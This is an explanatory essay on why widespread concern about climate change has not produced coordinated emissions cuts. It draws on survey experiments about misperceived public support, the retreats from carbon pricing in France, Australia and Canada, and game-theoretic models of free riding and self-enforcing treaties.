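# Why Awareness of Climate Change Has Not Produced Coordinated Action, and How AI Risk Compares

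## What is known about climate change and how little policy has followed

Current climate change is the warming of the Earth, caused mainly by people burning coal, oil and gas, and the changes in rainfall, sea level and extreme weather that come with it. Burning these fuels and clearing forests release carbon dioxide, and farming and industry add other gases such as methane and nitrous oxide. These greenhouse gases let sunlight through but trap some of the heat that would otherwise escape to space, which is why the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares them to a blanket. UNEP says the air now holds more carbon dioxide than at any point in at least the last 2 million years. The world is roughly 1.4°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

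Almost every government accepts this account and has joined treaties that rest on it. The United States is now the major exception. President Trump has called climate change a hoax, as NDTV notes, and his administration has withdrawn the country from the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty. In surveys, most people elsewhere and a majority of Americans say they want their governments to do more. Yet global emissions in 2025 were about as high as they have ever been.

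### Sixty years of warnings

In November 1965, the President's Science Advisory Committee sent Lyndon Johnson a report on pollution. In an appendix on carbon dioxide, a panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle estimated that fossil fuels would raise the concentration of the gas by about a quarter by 2000, and that this might be enough to change the climate measurably. The only remedy the panel discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, and it did not propose burning less fuel.

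By the late 1970s scientists had computer models of how carbon dioxide warms the climate, and the White House asked the US National Academy of Sciences whether the models were reliable. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney concluded that they were reliable on the main point. The Charney report estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave 3°C as its best estimate in 2021, with a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

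UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization founded the IPCC in 1988. Its scientists assess published research rather than conducting new studies for it, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This procedure is slow, but it makes it hard for governments to claim afterwards that they didn't know the findings.

Four years later, at the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, governments opened the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change for signature. Its members promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, and the richer ones accepted a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Nearly every country has joined. So by 1992 the danger was publicly known and officially acknowledged, and each government could see that the others had acknowledged it.

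The convention did not put a number on "dangerous". The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted under that convention in 2015, did so by committing them to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each member writes and submits its own national pledge, an emissions plan that treaty texts call a nationally determined contribution (NDC).

Emissions kept rising throughout this period. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives average growth of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. Compounding those rates puts 2025 emissions more than 50% above the 1990 level, which the richer countries had aimed to return to.

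### Why the running total matters

Most pollution problems ease soon after the pollution stops. Smog clears within days. Carbon dioxide behaves differently, because nature removes it slowly. Oceans, soils and plants take up roughly half of what people emit, and much of the remainder stays in the air for centuries, some of it for millennia. (Methane, by contrast, mostly breaks down within a decade or so.) Each year's emissions therefore add to a stock that earlier years have left behind, and the temperature follows the stock. To a good approximation, warming from carbon dioxide is proportional to everything people have emitted since industrialisation began:

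warming in °C ≈ 0.45 × (total carbon dioxide emitted, in billions of tonnes ÷ 1,000)

The factor 0.45 is the IPCC's best estimate from 2021, and the true value could plausibly be a good deal lower or higher. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 200 billion in five years, which the formula converts to 0.09°C of warming. UNEP's latest assessment gives a similar figure, with every five years of emissions at today's level raising peak warming by around 0.1°C. Its executive summary, which contains this figure, is reproduced in Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

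Constant emissions therefore cause steady warming, and halving them only halves its pace. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) says of that year's flat total that emissions have to fall a long way, not just stop growing. Warming from carbon dioxide stops roughly when emissions reach net zero, meaning that people remove as much of the gas from the air as they add. A government that postpones a cut must later cut faster, or pay to take carbon dioxide back out of the air, if it wants to end at the same temperature.

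### The economist's vocabulary

A cement works pays for its limestone, fuel and staff, but not for the damage from the heatwaves and floods that its carbon dioxide makes slightly more likely. Most of that damage will fall on people in other countries or people not yet born. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who cause it. When emitters ignore such costs, burning coal looks cheaper than it is, and people burn too much of it.

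The remedy most economists favour is a carbon price, which makes emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release. A government can set the price directly as a tax, or it can issue a limited number of permits and let firms trade them. If the price is $60 a tonne, a firm that can avoid emitting a tonne for $40 will do so, while one that would have to spend $100 will pay the $60 instead. The cheapest cuts therefore happen first, and officials do not need to know where they are. Cutting emissions by any means, or removing greenhouse gases from the air, is called mitigation.

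A carbon price addresses the externality within one country. Countries face a further difficulty in acting together because a stable climate is a public good, so nobody can be excluded from it, whether or not they helped to pay for it. If Germany spends heavily on mitigation, Brazil and Australia benefit too. Any country can therefore free ride, enjoying the result while leaving the cost to others. Political scientists disagree about how much of countries' actual record on climate policy free riding explains.

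### The gap in 2026

Each year UNEP estimates the emissions gap, which is the difference between the emissions that pledges imply and those that a temperature goal allows. The seventeenth edition of its *Emissions Gap Report* came out on 21 October 2026, less than three weeks before that year's UN climate conference, COP31, opened in Turkey.

UNEP estimates that global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The total is lower than in 2024 by 0.1 billion tonnes in UNEP's summary, or 0.16 billion in Carbon Brief's more exact figure. Both differences are much smaller than the uncertainty of plus or minus 5.5 billion tonnes, and UNEP declines to conclude that emissions have peaked. Emissions from fossil fuels rose, but emissions from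 land use fell enough to offset the increase, partly because wildfires burned less than in 2024. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist and one of UNEP's lead authors, warns that land-use emissions are highly uncertain and fluctuate from year to year.

More importantly, UNEP now considers it impossible to keep warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit. It has replaced its old benchmark with a "lowest possible" overshoot, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century and then has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The table compares the cuts countries have pledged with those needed for this scenario and for an easier one that stays below 2°C. All cuts are relative to 2025, and the brackets give UNEP's ranges across modelled pathways.

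| | Cut by 2030 | Cut by 2035 | Cut by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% (15–36) | 45% (30–60) | 69% (60–76) |
| Below 2°C | 11% (0–23) | 24% (9–51) | 37% (26–73) |
| National pledges, if countries fully meet them | 5–8% | 11–15% | – |

To follow UNEP's overshoot pathway, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% in ten years, but they have pledged 11 to 15%. The pathway requires a fall of 5.7% a year, while the pledges amount to less than 2%. The gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of what the world emitted in 2025, even counting the pledges that poorer countries have made conditional on outside help. For the 2°C scenario, the gap is 6 billion tonnes. The pledges fall within the very wide range for that scenario, at the end with the smallest cuts, but a pathway that cuts so little by 2035 requires larger cuts afterwards, because warming depends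 on total emissions over time.

Even the 45% would not be enough on its own. To bring warming back down to 1.5°C, people would also have to take some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air this century and store it for good, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). That is about eight years of current emissions, and UNEP doubts whether removal on that scale is possible.

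UNEP also estimates that warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100, and continue after that, if governments keep their current policies and add no new ones. If they meet all their national pledges and make similar efforts later, warming could reach 2.6°C. It could be limited to about 2.1°C if they also achieve their net-zero targets, most of which are decades away. These estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, but they do not depend on one team's method. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment published in November, gives 2.7°C under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. Its estimates are also 2.6°C for the pledges alone and 2.1°C for the pledges and net-zero targets together.

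### Three claims about the shortfall

The claim that the world has failed to act on climate change can mean different things, and the evidence supports some of them better than others. Coordinated action would mean that countries together cut emissions enough to meet the agreed goal, each doing its part on the understanding that the others are doing theirs. This doesn't require equal cuts or a world government. But it requires more than many countries cutting emissions at the same time, since a government that builds solar farms because they are the cheapest source of power would build them even without a treaty.

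Countries have taken some action on climate change. UNEP found that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade, by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes. Growth in global emissions has slowed by about half. Renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected at the time of the Paris Agreement, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026), a summary by a research institute whose scientists worked on the UNEP report. The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026) adds that coal and oil supply has grown more slowly than projected and that climate policies have cut emissions in many places. Global emissions are still rising, however, because another 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion tonnes over the same decade.

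Temperature projections have improved too, though by how much depends on the starting point. UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025) puts the projections from the time of the Paris Agreement at 3 to 3.5°C. The newspaper Dawn, covering the same UNEP report, puts them at around 4°C. Today's projection is 2.8°C, so the improvement is between 0.2 and 1.2°C. It cannot all be credited to policy, let alone to the treaty, because cheaper solar panels and revised methods also changed the projections. The improvement has also largely stopped. Climate Action Tracker finds that collective progress has stalled for five years in a row, with advances in some countries offset by retreats in others.

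The second claim, that governments have done less than they promised, is true, but the shortfall looks modest on paper. Current policies would lead to only 0.2°C more warming than full delivery of the pledges. This small gap is not reassuring, for two reasons. First, weak pledges are easy to meet. Rogelj observes that many countries still need stronger policies to meet their pledges, and that those on track have typically set targets weaker than where present trends would take them anyway. Second, after the United States left the Paris Agreement, UNEP replaced its pledge in the calculation with the country's current policies. Mail & Guardian explains that this change accounts for most of the apparent narrowing of the gap between pledges and policies. A year earlier, with the American pledge still included, PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) gave 2.3 to 2.5°C for the pledges and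 2.8°C for current policies, a difference of up to 0.5°C.

That withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions also explain why the outlook on pledges worsened between the two editions, UNEP co-author Anne Olhoff told NDTV. The new pledges countries submitted in the meantime made a negligible difference, according to IIASA.

The evidence is strongest for the third claim, that governments have done less than their own goals require. They said they would keep warming well below 2°C and pursue 1.5°C, but even if every country fully delivered its pledge, warming would reach 2.6°C. Meeting every net-zero target would still leave it above 2°C. Most of the shortfall therefore arises because the pledges each government wrote alone are too weak to meet the goals they adopted together. Broken promises add to the shortfall, but a theory that explained only broken promises would miss the larger part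 of it.

### Causes to examine

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can be true. People may keep quiet because they underestimate how many of their fellow citizens want action. Each country may gain by leaving emissions cuts to others, and treaties may be too weak to change that. The decisive conflict may instead be within countries, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, with the owners of coal, oil and gas especially well placed to block it. Companies that accept the science may keep emitting because their competitors do. Much of the damage also comes after the people who would bear the burden of preventing it have left office or died. These explanations lead to different predictions about which countries and firms should have acted and when, and the record is now long enough to check them. Several are also relevant to efforts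 to limit the risks of advanced AI, where developers and governments have also publicly acknowledged a danger while continuing to compete.

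## Why public concern does not turn into public pressure

Most people in most countries are already worried about climate change, but their concern is lost at later steps, before it threatens a politician's job. Worried citizens have to believe that enough other people share their worry, and then speak or act where others can see it. At election time, they have to care more about climate than about prices, health care or immigration, and be ready to switch parties over it. They also have to accept the particular measure on offer, including what it costs them. Finally, politicians have to notice their concern.

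### Willing people who expect others to be unwilling

The best evidence on the early steps comes from the Global Climate Change Survey, which the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published in 2024. The polling company Gallup put their questions to 129,902 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. These countries account for 96% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 92% of its population.

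Worldwide, 89% of respondents thought their national government should do more to fight global warming, and 86% thought people in their country should try to fight it. 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and another 6% said they would give less. A majority was willing to give the 1% in 114 of the 125 countries surveyed.

The economists then asked people to guess how many of 100 others in their country would agree to give 1%. The average guess was 43, which is 26 points too low. Our World in Data notes that people guessed too low in every country surveyed.

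Saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying, so the share who would pay is surely lower than 69%. The answers are still somewhat informative, because in a separate American sample, people who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who said no. In the typical country where Gallup interviewed by telephone, only 9% of the people it tried to reach took part. But the climate questions came near the end of a long general poll, so people's interest in climate is unlikely to have determined whether they took part.

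People in rich countries were also less willing to contribute. In the richest fifth of countries, 62% would give 1% of their income, compared with 78% in the poorest fifth. Support is therefore weakest where people tend to emit the most and can best afford to cut emissions.

Andre and his co-authors suggest several reasons why people underestimate how much others care about climate change. News coverage gives sceptics more room than their numbers justify, interest groups campaign to spread doubt, and people may see slow progress and conclude that their neighbours do not care. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) found that in all 11 countries surveyed, people overestimated the share of their compatriots who deny that the climate is changing by 6 to 11 percentage points, which fits the first explanation.

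Policymakers also underestimate public support. Those surveyed at the UN Environment Assembly guessed that 37% of the world's public would contribute, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford social scientists find policymakers underestimate public support for climate action*. That is even lower than what members of the public guessed about their own compatriots.

### How a majority can stay at home

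Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people hold a view but wrongly think most others do not. It can prevent action even when nobody is selfish.

In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 69 would join a march for a climate law if they expected at least 50 others to come, and the other 31 would never march. Each of the 69 guesses that only 43 people are willing, so they all stay home. The townspeople see that nobody marched and conclude that their neighbors do not care, which makes them even less likely to turn out next time.

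If each of the 69 had expected the other 68 to come, all of them would have gone, and their expectations would have been correct. People want the same thing in both cases, and only their expectations change. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if enough others do.

Writing to each resident with the true figure may not solve the town council's problem. Suppose Anna learns from her letter that 69 people are willing. If she does not know that her neighbours received the same letter, she may think that they still believe the number is 43 and will stay at home, so she stays at home too. The town lacks common knowledge of the figure. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An announcement in front of the whole town would make the figure common knowledge, because each person would see the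 others hearing it.

In reality, people vary in how much company they need before they will protest, from those who will march alone to those who need a thousand companions. This is why towns see small climate protests rather than none. But a small protest can stay small if the next most willing person needs more company than it provides. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, model how misperceptions of what others think form and change, and argue that they can trap a society in outdated norms.

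### What happens when people learn the true figure

The example assumes that people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. The global survey offers some support for this. For each additional percentage point of compatriots a respondent expected to be willing to contribute, the respondent's own chance of being willing was 0.46 percentage points higher. If this relationship were entirely causal, correcting the 26-point underestimate would raise willingness by about 12 points, from 69% to 81%.

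However, the 0.46 is a correlation, and causation may run the other way. People tend to assume that others resemble them, an error known as the false consensus effect, so being willing to pay could lead someone to expect that others would pay too. To test which causes which, researchers have to change people's beliefs about others and see whether their behavior changes.

The same four economists did this in the United States in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024). They asked 6,000 American adults to each split $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and said they would carry out 25 of the decisions with real money. Before the participants decided, the economists told one group that 62% of Americans say they try to fight global warming, and another that 79% think people should try. A third group saw neither figure.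 The first figure raised donations by $12 (4.7%) and the second by $16 (6.3%). Both also raised support for climate policies, and the effects were larger among people sceptical about climate change.

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Geiger and colleagues told people who accept human-caused climate change how many of their compatriots agree. These people were then slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but the difference was so small that the true effect may be zero. They were no more willing to change how they live and no more supportive of government action. In a follow-up in Brazil, people who saw the message gave estimates of public agreement about 11 points higher, so they had probably taken it in.

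*Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* (Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Germany around the September 2021 election. Half of the 2,801 participants saw a page of poll results showing strong public support for climate measures. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of public support were still 2 to 3 points higher than the other half's on most questions. Among the third of participants who started with the lowest estimates, the difference on a carbon tax was about 8 points. But the information did not change people's own views on climate policy or their plans to fly less or use public transport. It made them think some climate laws were more likely to pass, but that effect had gone by the second interview.

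*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, the preprint of an article that the psychologist Kevin Tiede and his colleagues published in July 2026, reports five experiments with 5,081 people in Germany and the United States. In one, described in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026), 37% said they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did when the researchers gave them the chance. Participants guessed that 34% of the others had said yes, which was nearly right, and that 23% had donated, which was almost six times the actual share. In two further experiments, people who learned that 68% were willing to donate became more willing to say they would donate themselves, but they did not donate more.

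Tiede's team has a simpler explanation for the misjudgments than media bias or campaigning. People who are unsure of a percentage guess towards the middle, so they underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. This probably accounts for some of the gap in the global survey. But it could only lower guesses from the true 69 percent towards 50, and the worldwide average was 43, so people must also start with a pessimistic view of their compatriots.

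The American result may differ from the others partly because participants were dividing money they had just been offered, minutes after reading the figure. On average they gave away half of it, whereas few people give away half their wages. Together, the experiments suggest that correcting beliefs does little to change behaviour that requires sacrifice, and certainly does not produce the 12 points that the correlation implied.

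These studies are a weaker test of the march example. Each participant read the figure alone, like Anna with her letter, and had no reason to think that the rest of the country had read it too. The tasks were also mostly private, such as giving money or planning to fly less, which people can do without waiting for others to join. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher whom Milligan quotes, suggests that people may need to experience a norm rather than hear about it, and that visible acts such as protesting may influence others more than donations do. This is plausible, but no one has yet shown that a public announcement of support changes how a country votes. Until someone does, pluralistic ignorance looks like an obstacle that cheap information campaigns will not remove.

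### Do people wait for other countries?

People might also not press for climate policy because they expect other countries to do nothing. Politicians often appeal to this expectation when they argue that cutting emissions is pointless while China or India keeps building coal plants. If voters reasoned the same way, they would support climate policy at home only when other countries acted too.

Tingley and Tomz (2013) studied public opinion in the United States and 25 other countries and found that most people do not want their own country's emissions cuts to depend on cuts elsewhere. Their paper, *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, also reports that citizens support economic sanctions against polluting countries and are willing to shame them in international forums, especially when those countries are breaking a treaty.

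In survey experiments in the United States and China, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer found that news of other countries missing their targets did little to reduce support for the Paris agreement (*Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*, 2019).

Respondents pay nothing to say they support an agreement, though, and their answers change when a policy would cost them money. In another article of the same year, *Could revenue recycling make effective carbon taxation politically feasible?*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer asked Americans and Germans about specific carbon taxes. They found that returning the revenue could win a majority for a tax of $50 to $70 a tonne, but only if other industrialised countries adopted similar taxes. For *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran experiments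 in ten large emitters. A government's unconditional pledge to act raised support in other countries for ambitious policy, but an offer to act if others did had no such effect.

These findings can be reconciled. The 0.46 in the global survey concerns fellow citizens, while Tingley and Tomz asked about other countries. Few people make their support for climate action in principle depend on what other countries do, but more do when the action is a tax they will pay. A government that does nothing therefore cannot claim that its voters insist on waiting for China, but it can fairly say that a high carbon tax is easier to win support for when trading partners have one too.

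### Why concerned voters rarely change their vote

Even a vocal majority has little power if politicians know its members will vote on other issues. In January 2023, 37% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that dealing with climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress, placing it 17th of 21 issues. Many of the remaining respondents also wanted action on climate change, but cared more about lower prices or better schools.

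Politicians care about how many votes a policy will move. Suppose 890 of a district's 1,000 voters want the government to do more about the climate, but only 20 of those 890 would abandon the governing party if it did nothing. If 60 voters would abandon it over more expensive petrol, taxing petrol keeps 20 votes and loses 60, even though 89% of the district favours more action. Some of the 60 may well be among the 890. Voters also give governments less credit for preventing a disaster than for spending money after one, which makes it hard to raise the number who would punish inaction.

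Party loyalty further reduces the number of votes that climate policy could swing. In the same Pew survey, 59% of Democrats and Democratic leaners called climate a top priority, compared with 13% of Republicans and Republican leaners. Democrats who care intensely about warming are unlikely to vote Republican over it, so Democratic leaders risk little by disappointing them and Republican leaders have little hope of winning them. Countries with proportional representation give such voters another option, usually a green party, which makes their threat to leave more credible.

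More education does not necessarily close the partisan divide. In the American donation study, Democrats gave about $45 more than Republicans with similar incomes, values and other characteristics. Among Republicans, those with a college degree gave $27 less than those without one. Andre and colleagues mention the possibility that educated people are better at finding reasons for what their own side already believes. The information about other Americans increased Republicans' donations at least as much as Democrats', but an effect of $12 or $16 is too small to close a $45 gap.

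### Wanting action without wanting the bill

Much of the support in surveys is for goals, or for measures whose cost respondents do not see. Barnfield and colleagues showed their German participants polls in which 95% supported more solar power. In another poll, 84% of Germans thought the government was doing too little for the climate. In the researchers' own survey, only 41% agreed that Germany should tax all goods and services according to their emissions, and 28% supported a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030.

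The wording explains some of the difference. In an earlier poll, 73% called a tax on aviation fuel a rather good idea, whereas 60% in the researchers' survey agreed that the government should impose one. But wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 28% and 84%.

Germans overestimated support for these costlier policies, with median guesses of 47% for the carbon tax and 33% for the car ban. Pluralistic ignorance therefore affects beliefs about support for climate action in general more than for costly policies. A politician would be wrong to think that few people care about the climate, but may be right to think that a carbon tax lacks majority support.

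Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Stefanie Stantcheva and colleagues studied the reasons for such opposition in *Fighting Climate Change* (2022), a survey of more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. They asked in detail about three policies: a ban on combustion-engine cars, a green infrastructure programme, and a carbon tax that returns its revenue to households in cash. In the richer countries, the infrastructure programme was the most popular and the carbon tax the least, although the cash payments can leave poorer households better off.

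Three beliefs predicted support for a policy: that it would cut emissions, that it would not hurt poor people, and that the respondent's own household would not lose from it. The researchers also showed some participants videos. A video about the damage from climate change had little effect on support, while one that explained how the policies work and who gains and loses from them raised it noticeably. Many participants also said their willingness to live more sustainably would depend on financial help and on whether the well-off changed their behaviour too. This is a form of conditional cooperation, but it concerns fairness within a country.

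### Three retreats from carbon pricing

France, Australia and Canada all introduced carbon prices that ordinary people noticed, and all three gave way to opposition. Differences between the cases help to separate the effect of cost from the effects of unfairness and distrust.

| | France | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per tonne at the time | €44.60, due to reach €55 in 2019 | A$24.15 | C$80 |
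| What households got back | Energy vouchers for poorer households, with most revenue going to the state budget | Tax cuts and higher benefits | Regular payments to every household |
| How it ended | Government cancelled the 2019 rise in December 2018 | New government repealed the price in July 2014 | Government set the consumer charge to zero from April 2025 |

Cost was most important in France. The planned fuel tax rise would have added 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel in January 2019, after a year in which higher oil prices had already made fuel more expensive. Rural commuters had no practical alternative to driving. Still, the sum was modest for most people, and 6.5 cents alone does not easily explain a national revolt. President Macron's government had recently abolished most of the wealth tax, so drivers in small towns could see themselves as paying for a tax cut for the rich. The protesters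 complained about both the fuel tax and the wealth tax cut.

The yellow vests they wore also helped solve the problem that people are reluctant to protest when they don't know whether others will join them. French law requires every driver to keep a high-visibility vest in the car, and sympathisers began to display theirs on the dashboard. Each driver could see how many others agreed and knew that the others could see it too, while supporters of the tax had no such signal.

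Distrust then made mistaken beliefs hard to correct. In early 2019, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked French people about a carbon tax whose revenue would be divided equally among all adults. Most rejected it, according to *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022). They overestimated what they would lose, wrongly thought the tax would hit the poor hardest, and doubted that it would cut emissions. Douenne and Fabre estimate that a majority would have approved if people had held accurate beliefs on all three points, but few changed their minds when given the facts. Fabre has since told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that many people censor themselves because they think their support for climate action is unfashionable. The French results show that real opposition to a particular tax can exist alongside that silence.

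Cost explains much less in Australia, where distrust and party competition seem to have done more harm than the carbon price itself. The Treasury estimated that the price would cost the average household A$9.90 a week and that compensation would average A$10.10. But electricity bills had been climbing for years because of spending on the grid, and voters blamed the tax for the whole increase. Prime Minister Julia Gillard had also said before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under her government, so her opponent, Tony Abbott, could attack the policy as a broken promise as well as a burden. His former chief of staff later acknowledged that they had deliberately made the fight about household budgets rather than the environment. The tax helped Abbott win the 2013 election, but so did the three years Gillard's party had spent fighting over its leadership.

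Canada is the strongest counterexample to the idea that rebates make a carbon price popular. The government returned most of the revenue directly to households, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 in the last full year. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent watchdog, found that most households got back more than they paid in the charge, but many Canadians did not know this. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger et al., 2022) tracked Canadian opinion before and after the charge began in 2019. People underestimated their rebates, and their views of the rebates depended more on which party they supported than on how much they received. Telling people the exact amount they received did not raise support for the carbon price, and it may have lowered support among Conservative voters.

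The charge became more vulnerable when inflation rose in 2022 and the Conservative opposition campaigned to abolish it. In October 2023 the government exempted heating oil, which many homes in the Atlantic provinces use, while people elsewhere still paid the charge on natural gas. This gave some substance to the complaint that the charge was unfair. Mark Carney, who had supported carbon pricing before entering politics, ended the consumer charge when he became prime minister in March 2025 and won the election the following month.

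In Canada, what households believed the carbon price cost them mattered more than what it actually cost them, and unfairness became a factor late on. In France, real cost and unfairness came first. Voters do not always punish a carbon price. Canada's governing party won the 2019 and 2021 elections with the charge in place, and Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, with the rate rising above €100 a tonne. Carney also kept the separate carbon price on large industrial emitters, which most voters never see on a bill.

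## Why each country gains by leaving the cuts to others

Even if a government persuades its voters to accept a lasting carbon price, its country pays the full cost of the resulting emissions cuts, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Economists model this problem as a public-goods game between states. The game leaves out almost everything about domestic politics, but it shows how governments that agree completely about the danger can still make only a small fraction of the cuts that would be best for all of them.

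### Ten identical countries

Imagine N identical countries that each choose how far to cut emissions, a quantity economists call abatement. Let q be one country's abatement and Q the total. Every unit of abatement, wherever it takes place, is worth b to each country. Abatement costs a country cq²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last, because a sensible government makes the cheapest cuts first. Each country's payoff is therefore:

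payoff = bQ − cq²/2

A country deciding alone cuts emissions until the benefit to itself of one more unit, b, equals the cost of that unit, cq, where q is the amount it has already cut. It therefore cuts b/c. If all N countries decided together, they would count the benefit to every country, Nb, and each would cut Nb/c, which is N times as much.

With ten countries and b and c both equal to 1, each country cuts 1 unit when it decides alone. Total abatement is then 10 units, and each country's net benefit is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. At the joint optimum, each country cuts 10 units, total abatement is 100 units, and each country's net benefit is 100 − 50 = 50.

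Now suppose nine countries cut 10 units each and the tenth cuts only 1. The total cut falls to 91 units, but the tenth country's net benefit rises from 50 to 90.5, because it loses 9 in benefits and saves 49.5 in costs. The other nine lose 9 each, or 81 in total, twice what the tenth country gains.

Cutting 1 unit is also the better choice if the others defect, because a country that cuts 10 while the other nine cut 1 each ends up with −31. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated. A country that defects still makes the cuts whose benefits to itself at least cover their cost. A country whose emissions are falling may therefore be free riding.

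Every country in this example knows all the payoffs and knows that the others know them, but this shared knowledge doesn't lead any of them to cut more. The people who stayed away from the march in the previous section would have gone if they had been sure others would go, whereas a country that is certain the other nine will cut 10 units each still prefers to cut 1. Learning that climate damage is worse than expected would raise b and lead countries to cut somewhat more. If b doubles, total abatement when countries act alone doubles to 20 units, but the optimum also doubles, to 200, so the gap between them widens from 90 to 180.

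### Why only three countries sign

Countries can try to remedy this with a treaty, but no authority can force a sovereign state to join one or stay in it. A lasting treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that such treaties do little when many countries share the resource.

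In the standard version of the game, countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. If the treaty has k members, each member cuts k units because it counts the benefit to all k, while each outsider cuts 1 unit.

A member that leaves reduces its own abatement from k to 1. The k − 1 remaining members now have one fewer country's benefit to count, so each of them cuts one unit less. Total abatement therefore falls by 2(k − 1), and the leaver loses that much benefit. It saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs, which is the same as (k − 1)(k + 1)/2. Leaving pays if the saving exceeds the loss:

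(k − 1)(k + 1)/2 > 2(k − 1), which means k > 3

| Members | Total abatement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

The largest self-enforcing agreement has three members. Each would do equally well by leaving, but economists still count the agreement as stable. A country outside it gets a payoff of 15.5, which would fall to 14 if it joined. The treaty raises total abatement from 10 to 16, while the optimum is 100.

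Adding more countries would not make the treaty larger, because whether a member gains by leaving does not depend on b, c or N. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, gives the general form, in which three members cut 3b/c each and every other country cuts b/c. With 200 countries like those in the example, the treaty would raise total abatement from 200 to 206, while the optimum is 40,000.

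The limit of three countries depends on assuming that benefits rise linearly with abatement and costs rise with its square. Other benefit and cost curves allow larger treaties, but Barrett notes that in the main alternatives, full cooperation among more than three countries is stable only when it achieves almost nothing beyond what those countries would have done anyway.

How many countries join also depends on how much the treaty requires each member to cut. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) lets members give other members' benefits a weight w between 0 and 1, where 1 means that they count those benefits as fully as their own. The largest stable treaty then has 1 + 2/w members, rounded down. With w = 1, this gives three again. With w = 2/9, all ten countries in the example join and each cuts 3 units, the same as each member of the three-country treaty, so the total rises to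 30.

Harstad uses this to explain why almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, which lets governments write their own pledges, while its predecessor, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, set binding targets for only 37. His formula gives 195 members when the weight is about 1/97. He chose that value to fit the actual membership, so the match is not independent evidence for the theory. Still, the model shows that nearly every country can join a treaty that remains far from the optimum.

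### Repetition, size and payments

Governments meet year after year, so they can reward and punish each other. Suppose all ten promise to cut 10 units each as long as the others do, and to return permanently to 1 unit each if anyone defects. A defector gains 40.5 once and then loses 40.5 in every later round. Any government that values the next round at least half as much as the present one would keep its promise. Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, known as folk theorems, for any number of sufficiently patient players.

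Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, objects that nobody would believe the threat. After one country defects, the other nine can get 41.5 each by cooperating without it and cutting 9 units apiece, but only 9.5 each by carrying out the punishment. Their diplomats can talk to each other, so they would probably agree to drop the punishment. Barrett shows that if countries can make only threats they would not want to renegotiate, full cooperation lasts only among a "small" number of countries, however patient they are. That number depends on the problem, and it can include all 200 or so countries only where there is little to gain from cooperating.

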